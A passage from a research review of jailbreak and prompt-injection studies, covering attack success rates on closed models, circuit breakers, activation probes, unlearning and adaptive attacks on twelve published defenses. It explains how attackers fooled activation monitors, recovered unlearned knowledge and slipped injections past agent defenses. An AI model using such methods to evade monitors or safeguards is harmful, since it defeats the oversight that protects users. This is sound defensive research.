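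The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across the group. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might add. These are some of the attack success rates, counted per prompt or per multi-turn attack:

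| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal attack success rates in the single-prompt test, but in the multi-turn test GPT-5.4's rate was more than twice Claude Opus 4.5's. The three Amazon models had lower rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-prompt test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models.

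Extra turns alone can't explain why the Amazon models did better. If the multi-turn attacks had begun with the same single prompts, and a success at any point had counted, the multi-turn ASR could hardly have been lower than the single-turn ASR. Conley and Chang used different material for the two tests, and many of the single prompts followed ready-made manipulation templates to which the Nova models may have been unusually vulnerable. This also affects the increases, since some of the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 may be due to different attacks or requests rather than more turns. The two Grok settings make a fairer comparison because they faced the same tests, and turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn ASR.

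*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't combine single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn rates into one curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules match. Multi-turn attacks also differ in how many retries they allow. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared several of these attacks under their original budgets and under tighter limits, and found that some depended on the larger budgets much more than others.

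A jailbreak can succeed in a short conversation. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacking model to persuade four other models over up to five turns, and its successful attacks averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 turns. However, training had rewarded the attacker more for succeeding early, so much of the effort went into that training and isn't included in the turn count.

### Do newer models need larger budgets?

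Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. The paper expands the June 2026 red-team study that supplied the previous section's TAP results, adding the newer Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful.

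Old fixed jailbreaks, such as encoded text and role-play templates, hardly worked. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1. All three models faced TAP, which had three rounds of revision per request, and a persuasion attack that reworded each request once without feedback:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
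| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, only where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, only where the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 did best, but under TAP this was mostly because it often returned no text. Across the two attacks, it returned text on only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. A blank reply stops the attack, but it may come from a separate safeguard, in which case it is weak evidence about refusal training. When Fable 5 did return text, TAP broke it about as often as it broke Opus 4.8.

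Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and did worst overall, especially against persuasion. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap. Fable 5.1 also does better than Opus 4.8 if one or two judges are enough to count an attack as successful. Fable 5 does best under every judging rule. More than half of TAP's successful attacks on Fable 5.1 needed only the first step, as with Fable 5.

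Other comparisons don't show steady progress either. In Cisco's multi-turn test, the attack success rate was 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.2% for the older Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had similar rates. The developer seems to matter more than the release date. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried 40 of their best attacks on gpt-oss:120B, unchanged, against closed models, 70% worked on GPT-5 and on Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

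Few studies report how much effort it took to break each model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual attack success rate counts an attack that succeeds with one query the same as one that uses its whole budget. The paper proposes a score that gives less credit for successes that take more steps. Such a score would show when a newer model takes longer to break, even if the attacker still succeeds.

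Franco's low rates also come from general-purpose attacks with small budgets. Franco ran PAIR on only some of the requests, and it succeeded on 7.7% of those against Opus 4.8. In 2023, PAIR had succeeded on 4% of requests to Claude 2.0, but Andriushchenko and colleagues later broke that model on every request they tried, with at most ten restarts. The requests and judges differed, but Claude 2.0's low score against PAIR did not predict how it would do against an attack designed for it.

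## What happened to defenses that act on a model's internal representations?

A model trained to refuse can still write a harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. In 2024, researchers tried to remove that ability by changing the activations that lead to harmful answers. Two such defenses, circuit breakers and unlearning, did very well in their first tests, but other researchers broke both within months.

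### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their activations go off course when they begin a harmful answer. The training uses harmful text x_s and ordinary text x_r, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Write h₀(x) for the original model's activations on text x, and h(x) for those of the model in training. The loss is

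$$c_s\,\max\bigl(0,\cos(h(x_s),h_0(x_s))\bigr)\;+\;c_r\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert_2.$$

The first term of the training loss reaches zero when the activations on harmful text are at right angles to their original directions. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. It takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. Afterwards, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to lapse into gibberish.

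Zou and colleagues expected this to work against attacks they had never seen. An attacker can word a request in countless ways, but the model presumably has to pass through similar internal states to produce the same harmful answer. The cinema's chatbot, for example, must represent the film's ending before it can reveal it, however a customer asks. If the internal states are similar, a defender needs to cover only the harmful outputs, not every way of asking for them. A long answer also takes many steps, and the attack has to keep working through all of them.

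The argument depends on harmful answers sharing a limited set of internal states, which the training examples can cover. One of the paper's own experiments hinted at a problem, because models trained on a single category of harm resisted that category well but were less protected against others, especially when the training category was narrow.

The main results were still impressive. These are some of the ASRs on HarmBench requests for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and for Cygnet, a version that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations:

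| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the reply) | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Input embedding | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Average over ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The model with circuit breakers lost almost nothing on capability tests, but it refused 6.2% of a sample of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Attack budgets included one generic opening per request for prefilling, six languages for the multilingual attack, and 1,000 optimization steps for an attack on a model that reads images. These attacks were general methods that weren't designed to get around circuit breakers.

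### Better settings and a better target

The input embedding attack optimizes the numbers that a model uses to represent words, rather than the words themselves. A month after the original paper, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three changes to the attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They changed the optimizer, started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, and sampled 20 answers per request during the search, counting the attack as successful if any was harmful.

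The first two changes required no extra computation and raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on a Mistral model. Sampling the 20 answers as well raised it to 100% on both. About half of the increase therefore came from correcting the original test's poor attack settings, and the rest came from repeated sampling.

Anyone can run this attack on a model whose weights are public, but users of a closed chatbot can't, because they can only send text. Zou and colleagues had called the attack "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models. Even so, Zou and colleagues had offered the low success rates they measured for it as evidence about the worst case. The attack also succeeded every time on several models without circuit breakers, so it did not expose a weakness specific to circuit breakers.

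Later attacks used ordinary text. GCG optimizes a prompt to produce a compliant opening, which is a poor target against circuit breakers because they can let the opening through and ruin the rest. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced this target with the harmfulness of the model's own sampled answers, as scored by a judge. On 200 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers rose from 2% to 23%. The change of target seems to matter more than extra search steps. The search still needs the model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with an attack designed for that defense.

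### People with a chat window

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced red teamers at Scale AI roughly the access a chatbot user has. They could converse with the model and choose among three randomness settings, but couldn't see its internals or probabilities. Up to three people worked independently on each request, each for up to 30 minutes. An attack counted as a success only if human reviewers and GPT-4o confirmed it.

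The team used 240 HarmBench requests to test four defenses built on Llama 3 8B Instruct: circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training (LAT) and DERTA. LAT trains a model to stay safe when something disturbs its activations. DERTA, included as a comparison, is a form of refusal training that teaches a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human red teamers |
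| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated attacks each used a single turn. Cygnet's automated scores come from Zou and colleagues, possibly with a different system prompt, so they aren't strictly comparable with the human score. Even so, Cygnet looked safer than plain circuit breakers under automated attacks, but people broke it more often. The 70.4% figure excludes jailbreaks that worked only after Cygnet's circuit breaker had fired, because its chat site ended the conversation at that point. Including them raises the figure to 77.5%.

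Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense. The team published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material.

Access to the models can't explain these breaks, since the red teamers had less of it than some of the automated attacks did. Greater effort could explain part of the gap, because half an hour of a skilled person's time costs far more than a standard automated attack, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Conversation probably matters too, since about 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn.

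*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) automated Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request gradually, and ran it 20 times on each of ten goals. An automated scorer counted 54.2% of the attempts on the circuit-breaker model as successful, only slightly fewer than on the original Llama 3. The test was small, but it suggests that a multi-turn attack can beat circuit breakers without a human attacker.

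Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations in the paper's conclusion, which gives them a fair reply, but in the abstract they promised protection against "powerful unseen attacks". Several of the red teamers also complained, as users, that certain words seemed to set off the gibberish even in harmless medical questions, which suggests that the model was partly reacting to vocabulary.

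### Monitors that read activations

A defender can also monitor the activations without changing them, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognize signs of harm. Zou and colleagues' better probe cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 across five conditions from 32.6% to 6.8%. They noted that the attackers in this test didn't know about the probe.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, tested attackers who did. They set each probe to flag at most 1% of harmless text. Ordinary jailbreaks such as GCG and PAIR rarely got past the better probes, which usually caught at least 90% of them. The researchers then searched for additions to the prompt that minimized

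$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{monitor}},$$

where the first term is low when the model gives the harmful answer and the second is low when the monitor sees nothing wrong. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. In the embedding version of the attack, the share of harmful cases that a probe caught often fell from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked.

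Bailey and colleagues also let the defender retrain the monitor after each attack, using every attack so far, before the attacker searched again. After more than 70 rounds, the monitor recognized all the earlier attacks but still missed the newest one. They can't rule out that more rounds would favor the defender, but they saw no sign of it. This result counts against the assumption behind circuit breakers, because a model can apparently produce harmful answers from a great many internal states.

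The same paper reports a 95% attack success rate against circuit breakers, using a single embedding addition for all requests that was found without trying to fool any monitor. The researchers attribute this to aiming for a long harmful answer instead of just a compliant opening, which fits the REINFORCE result. The addition also hid the attack from many of the probes, so it may have worked by keeping the model's activations from resembling the harmful ones that circuit breakers are trained to disrupt.

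These attacks depend heavily on what the attacker can access. The embedding attacks require the model's weights. In a test of 20 requests using real text, attackers had the model's output probabilities and the probe's score, which an ordinary user doesn't have, and still only partly fooled the probes. The researchers looked for a single text addition that would work on every request and didn't find one. But additions made against one monitor often fooled others, so an attacker may be able to develop them against a substitute monitor.

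Evading a monitor can also make the model worse at its task. A model made to write database queries while evading monitors meant to detect them got more of the queries wrong. If the same holds for other difficult tasks, an attacker who evades the monitor may get less useful help.

### Unlearning

Refusal training and circuit breakers try to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that a successful jailbreak would find nothing. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with an unlearning method first called CUT and later RMU. In its later form, RMU minimizes the average over the training text of

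$$\lVert h(x_f)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\;+\;\alpha\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert_2^2,$$

where x_f is hazardous text, x_r is harmless text, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. Hazardous topics thus fill the model's activations with noise, while α sets how strongly the training protects everything else. Circuit breakers grew out of this method.

The original paper reported that unlearning cut Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple probes could recover little from the activations. The researchers also ran GCG on a larger model, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours. They took this as a sign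 that the unlearning would resist attacks.

Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU version of Zephyr:

| What the attackers did | Accuracy on the biology questions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 29.9% |
| Added text found by a modified GCG | 53.9% |
| Removed 0.9% of the weights | 54.0% |
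| Fine-tuned on ten harmless biology texts | 61.6% |
| Removed certain directions from the activations | 64.7% |
| Used the model as it was before unlearning | 64.4% |

The model can't have learned the missing material from ten harmless texts, so it must have retained that material. Ordinary refusal training on the same topics held up slightly better than RMU. The refusal-trained model's accuracy reached 57.3% under the best attack in the paper's main comparison.

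The modified GCG worked because it had a different target, not because it searched more. It looked for text that would stop the model from recognizing a hazardous topic, before RMU's noise began. Łucki and colleagues explain that this noise disrupts standard GCG, so its failure after seven hours was weak evidence of what knowledge the model contained. Image classifiers with obfuscated gradients had misled testers in much the same way.

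The other methods in the table need access to the weights or activations, but Li, Pan and colleagues had proposed RMU for closed models behind an interface and had reported that fine-tuning could undo it. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but argue that a method meant to remove knowledge should be tested for whether the knowledge is gone. Multiple-choice accuracy also overstates what an attacker gains. Some of the added text got the model to answer again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

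Scale AI's red teamers tested RMU without special access. Nathaniel Li, who had led the work on RMU, also led this study, which applied RMU to Llama 3 8B. The red teamers spent 240 hours on 43 open-ended biology questions, about five and a half hours each. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. They lacked technical training in the subject, and they did worse against RMU than against any of the other four defenses, so RMU did make the work harder.

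### What newer papers test

Although the models in these tests are long out of date, the attacks have become standard. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, tests its defense with brief fine-tuning, the removal of directions, and the GCG variant from Łucki and colleagues.

Fine-tuning is still the hardest of these attacks to withstand. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for 200 steps and found that no method it tested was robust, including its own. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) suggests that NPO, a popular method, is vulnerable because training leaves the model at a narrow low point of its loss, where small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning. A company that offers fine-tuning but keeps the weights can easily apply the unlearning again afterwards, but nobody can do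 that for a model that people have downloaded.

Some newer designs hold up better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the attacker also has the original model and trains the unlearned one to copy its activations. This attack recovered several times less knowledge from models unlearned with the paper's method than from those unlearned with the next best method. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) stores the knowledge to be removed (here, the text of the Harry Potter books) in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. With that part off, adversarial prompts recovered no more of the text than they did from a model retrained without the books. By contrast, ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to reverse unlearning by negative preference optimization (NPO).

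Many test budgets remain small. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) limits its fine-tuning attack to 400 examples and 150 steps, because a method that fails under those limits is unlikely to survive a stronger attack. That is reasonable, but passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness. *JPU* (2026) assembled about 70,000 jailbreaks from six attack methods, but a static collection, however broad, doesn't replace attacks adapted to the defense.

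Detectors have a similar history. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's activations, and standard GCG had never beaten it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) designed an attack around its detection rule and reached an ASR of up to 53.4%. The paper also proposes a replacement that compares activations across several layers and positions in the text. An attacker who knew everything about the new detector, including its threshold, succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a much harder test than circuit breakers first faced, but the detector's developers ran it themselves, and the history of image classifiers is a reason to wait for independent attacks before relying on the result.

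Another approach is to keep part of the monitor secret. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) assumes attackers who know how the monitor works but lack its secret key, so they can practice only on copies with other keys. It doesn't consider attackers who can query the real monitor. That omission is significant because activation probes are now moving into products, and if a product visibly blocks the requests its monitor flags, attackers can learn something about the monitor from every blocked request. Anthropic uses probes in its safeguard classifiers, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that they need little extra compute because they reuse numbers the model has already computed.

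## How did twelve published defenses fall to attacks designed for them?

Circuit breakers were one of twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the study appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. They tuned four general attack methods to each defense and gave the attacks more resources than the usual tests do.

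### Four versions of one loop

In all four methods, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them by how close they come to the goal, selects the most promising, and uses those to update how it writes the next batch. The methods differ mainly in who or what proposes the candidates.

Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient-based attack, GCG, only against RPO, a defense against jailbreaks. They consider gradient-based attacks brittle. A gradient points to small numerical changes, but text can change only by whole tokens.

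The team also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack. The model had no safety training, and the team gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defense. In each session, it sent a text to the defended system, received the output and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in total. The best of the five scores counted. The model had 32 sessions per sample, or 160 queries, and training then made it more likely to write the kind of text that had scored well.

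The search attack needed no training. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrote earlier attempts, and a second model graded each result from 1 to 10. The grades distinguished near misses from hopeless attempts, which a simple record of success or failure would not have done. The search also kept the best attempts of different lengths and kinds to avoid narrowing to one idea too early. It used eight candidates per iteration and up to 800 queries per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

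Finally, about 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They submitted texts and watched the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200, which gave people a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked.

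### The results

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, while attackers use prompt injections to try to make it take a harmful action. Nasr and colleagues used 80 combinations of user task and attack goal. The table below combines their detailed results with their summary chart, as described by Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*. The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

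| Defense | Type | Static or weak attack | Adaptive attack | Attack method | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | Search | AgentDojo |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | Search | AgentDojo |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% or 99% | Reinforcement learning, gradients | HarmBench |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 8% | 100% | Reinforcement learning | HarmBench |
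| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% | Reinforcement learning | Alpaca |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | Search | AgentDojo |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | Search | AgentDojo |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | Search | AgentDojo |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | Search | AgentDojo |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% (0% in the chart) | 90% | Search | AgentDojo |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | 80% | Reinforcement learning | OpenPromptInjection |
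| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | Search | AgentDojo |

Attacks designed for the defenses succeeded at least 90% of the time against nine of the twelve. But only about half of the twelve had looked excellent before they were attacked properly. RPO, circuit breakers, Meta-SecAlign, PIGuard, Data Sentinel and MELON went from a low attack success rate to a high one. Spotlighting, PromptGuard, Model Armor and StruQ were already doing badly against static attacks. Nasr and colleagues got the static figures on AgentDojo by running a standard attack template themselves, and it succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini with no defense. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely improved on that, and StruQ's static figure was 62%.

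### How each type failed

Prompting defenses change the model's input without changing the model. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text. RPO adds an optimized passage meant to make the model resist jailbreaks.

Many of the texts that beat spotlighting and sandwiching presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's own task. For example, an attacker might want the shopping assistant that reads toaster reviews to praise a kettle. If the attacker writes "forget the toaster and praise this kettle" on a page, that conflicts with the user's request, so repeating the request might help. But a reminder to review toasters changes little if the attacker writes that any fair toaster review starts with the kettle, because that doesn't conflict with the request.

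StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model instead. Both put outside text in a separate type of message and teach the model never to follow instructions found there. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, took ordinary training examples and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. For each resulting input x, they made a good answer y⁺, which does what the user asked, and a bad answer y⁻, which obeys the inserted instruction. Training then minimizes

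$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training pushes. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to where each started.

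The inserted instructions were simple. In 90% of the examples, a plain instruction appeared at the start or end of the data, and in the rest, the insertion imitated a new turn in the conversation. Against StruQ, most of the trained attacker's successes came from impersonating system-level messages. Against Meta-SecAlign, the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios, with a median of 37 queries to the first success.

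Nasr and colleagues see the same mistake here as in early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. They argue that training has to keep searching for new attacks, and that even then it protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for. R2D2, for example, resisted GCG but not reworded requests.

The filters check text before or after the main model handles it. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a Google product whose design isn't public. The texts that got past them often read like routine office notes. Whether such a note is an attack depends on what the user asked for, and a filter that judges it out of context can't block it without also blocking many real notes.

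PIGuard held up best, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time, but Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% with no defense. Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from blocking too much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would still hold up if it were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. Gemini still completed 72% of the tasks with PromptGuard, but PromptGuard stopped very few attacks.

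### Two defenses with a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. They are more cleverly designed than filters, and their original results were among the best.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) built the *DataSentinel* detector around a separate model trained to be unusually easy for instructions in a text to distract. The detector gives this model the outside text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. The text is presumably clean if the model repeats the key, and otherwise probably contains an instruction that diverted it. Training alternated between finding injections that misled the main application but still let the detection model repeat the key, and retraining the detection model to catch them. In the original tests, the detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks and almost never flagged clean text. Liu and colleagues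 also tried three adaptive attacks, assuming an attacker who knows everything except the key.

For the new test, the main model had one classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a message, and the attacker tried to switch it to another, such as spotting spam. The attacking model had no success at first. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, and it then improved them quickly. Because progress can come this suddenly, an attack's early failures are poor evidence that a defense is robust. The final text presented the new task as a version of the old one, and the detection model still returned the key.

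The 80% in the table is the application's accuracy on the attacker's task, while the other figures are attack success rates. An undefended model scores about the same on that task, and the attack got past the detector every time.

Liu and colleagues had warned that Data Sentinel is weaker when the injected task is the same as the user's. Here the tasks were different, so the defense was meant to handle them, although the attack seems to have worked by blurring the difference. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) later broke Data Sentinel with a different attack. A version of GCG with access to the model's weights but not the key found a 20-token string that succeeded on every held-out task.

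MELON is for agents that use tools. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent does what the planted text wants, whatever its user asked for. MELON therefore runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If both runs make nearly the same tool call, the call probably came from the planted text. Let C be the tool calls at the current step of the normal run and H all the calls so far in the neutral one. A separate model φ converts each call to a list of numbers, and MELON raises an alarm if, for any c in C and h in H,

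$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{\lVert\phi(c)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(h)\rVert}>\theta.$$

The left side is close to 1 when the calls are similar, and θ is the threshold. MELON combined with a prompting defense cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32% across four existing attacks.

MELON relies on planted text having the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' search found texts that triggered the harmful call only in the normal run, so MELON had no matching call to detect. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate reached 76% without the attacking model being told about MELON. Once the model had the paper and the implementation, it quickly found texts with different effects in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%.

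### Adaptation or just more attempts?

The two rates in the table measure different things. The static attack gets one try per scenario, while the search gets up to 800 and needs only one success, so some of the rise would have happened even if the search had learned nothing from its earlier tries.

Against spotlighting, the template succeeded 28% of the time and the search succeeded 99% of the time. Fourteen independent attempts, each with a 28% chance of success, would also give a 99% chance of at least one success. This comparison is rough because real scenarios differ in difficulty, but the rise alone doesn't show that the attacker learned anything.

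Even a static attack success rate of zero doesn't show whether the adaptive attacks succeeded because of feedback or because they made more attempts. By the rule of three, zero successes in 80 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of almost 4% per attempt, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would almost always produce at least one success. The study lacks a control, such as 800 varied attempts by an attacker that gets no feedback.

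The comparison on MELON comes closest to measuring the effect of adaptation, because the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when it could use the defense's design. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports results at two query budgets for an adapted version of Nasr and colleagues' method, run against MELON on Gemini 2.5. The static attack never worked there, while the adaptive attack succeeded 82% of the time within 200 queries and 90% within 500. Switching to an adaptive attack therefore helped much more than raising the budget from 200 to 500 queries. The percentages match whole numbers out of 61, so the test was probably small, but the 90% result is very close to the original 89%.

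Most successes also came early. This table shows how the search did with two different models behind each defense, along with the median number of queries to the first success:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
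| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

With Gemini, five of the seven defenses added fewer than ten queries to the median. These medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke, so they make the defenses look weaker than they were. Still, most of the breaks took no more than a few dozen queries, far fewer than the 10,000 attempts per request in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, although each query here also involved a strong model writing the attack and another grading it.

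The static template failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a static test would have given all eight rows the same perfect score. Adaptive attacks succeeded 47% to 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defenses offered no more robustness than an undefended model, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting cut the adaptive success rate from 75% to 47%. The search varied a lot between runs and was run only once per scenario, so small differences are unreliable, but 28 points is a large one. The summary chart uses Gemini, so it doesn't show this difference.

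The team believes that a bigger budget would also produce a high rate against GPT-5 Mini. That may be right, but they didn't show it. Since the search had usually stopped improving long before 800 queries, they suggest running several searches in parallel instead of one longer search.

### What the attackers could see

Some attackers had information that a criminal would probably lack. The search attacks on filters received each filter's verdict and confidence score. The reinforcement learning attacks used the probabilities that the defended model gave to the target text. The attack on Data Sentinel also used the probability that the detection model would repeat the secret key. Someone with the model's weights could calculate a similar probability using their own key, and Liu and colleagues had assumed such an attacker. But Google doesn't publish Model Armor's weights, and a real application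 doesn't have to reveal why it rejected something.

A detailed score can also mislead the attacker. In one attack on StruQ, the attacking model could choose both the target output and the text meant to produce it. It learned to repeat a phrase many times. This scored high because language models tend to continue a repetition, but it revealed nothing about StruQ. An automated test that relied on the score would have wrongly reported a break.

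This is one reason why the team's manual checks matter. The contest also needed manual checks because AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes got a result wrong, and human judges settled the appeals. In the main results, an attack counted as a success if the agent carried out the attacker's task, even if it abandoned the user's task, which the user might notice.

### People and the search on the same scenarios

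The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The contestants collectively succeeded on all of them, while the search succeeded on 69% with its 800 queries.

This compares many people's attempts with a single run of the search. Hundreds of people might try the same scenario, and only one had to succeed. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Nasr and colleagues expect that restarting the search several times would improve its results considerably. It is fair to conclude that people can find attacks that a search like this one misses, but the figures don't show that a typical skilled person beats it.

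Willison describes the human attackers as "defeating all defenses", which is a slight overstatement. The contest ran on AgentDojo, so it can't have covered the four defenses that the team tested on other benchmarks.

Counted per submission, the human attacks usually failed. These are the shares of submissions that succeeded in some of the challenges:

| Defense and model | Without the defense | With the defense |
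| --- | --- | --- |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| MELON, GPT-5 at low effort | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| PromptGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting, Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |

PromptGuard is unlikely to have made attacks easier. The submission rates are a poor way to rank defenses because different people chose different challenges, some sent many weak attempts, and those competing for the shortest-text prize resubmitted attacks that already worked. The rates do show how one person can need hundreds of tries against MELON on one model even though the crowd succeeds in every scenario.

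### Replies and newer defenses

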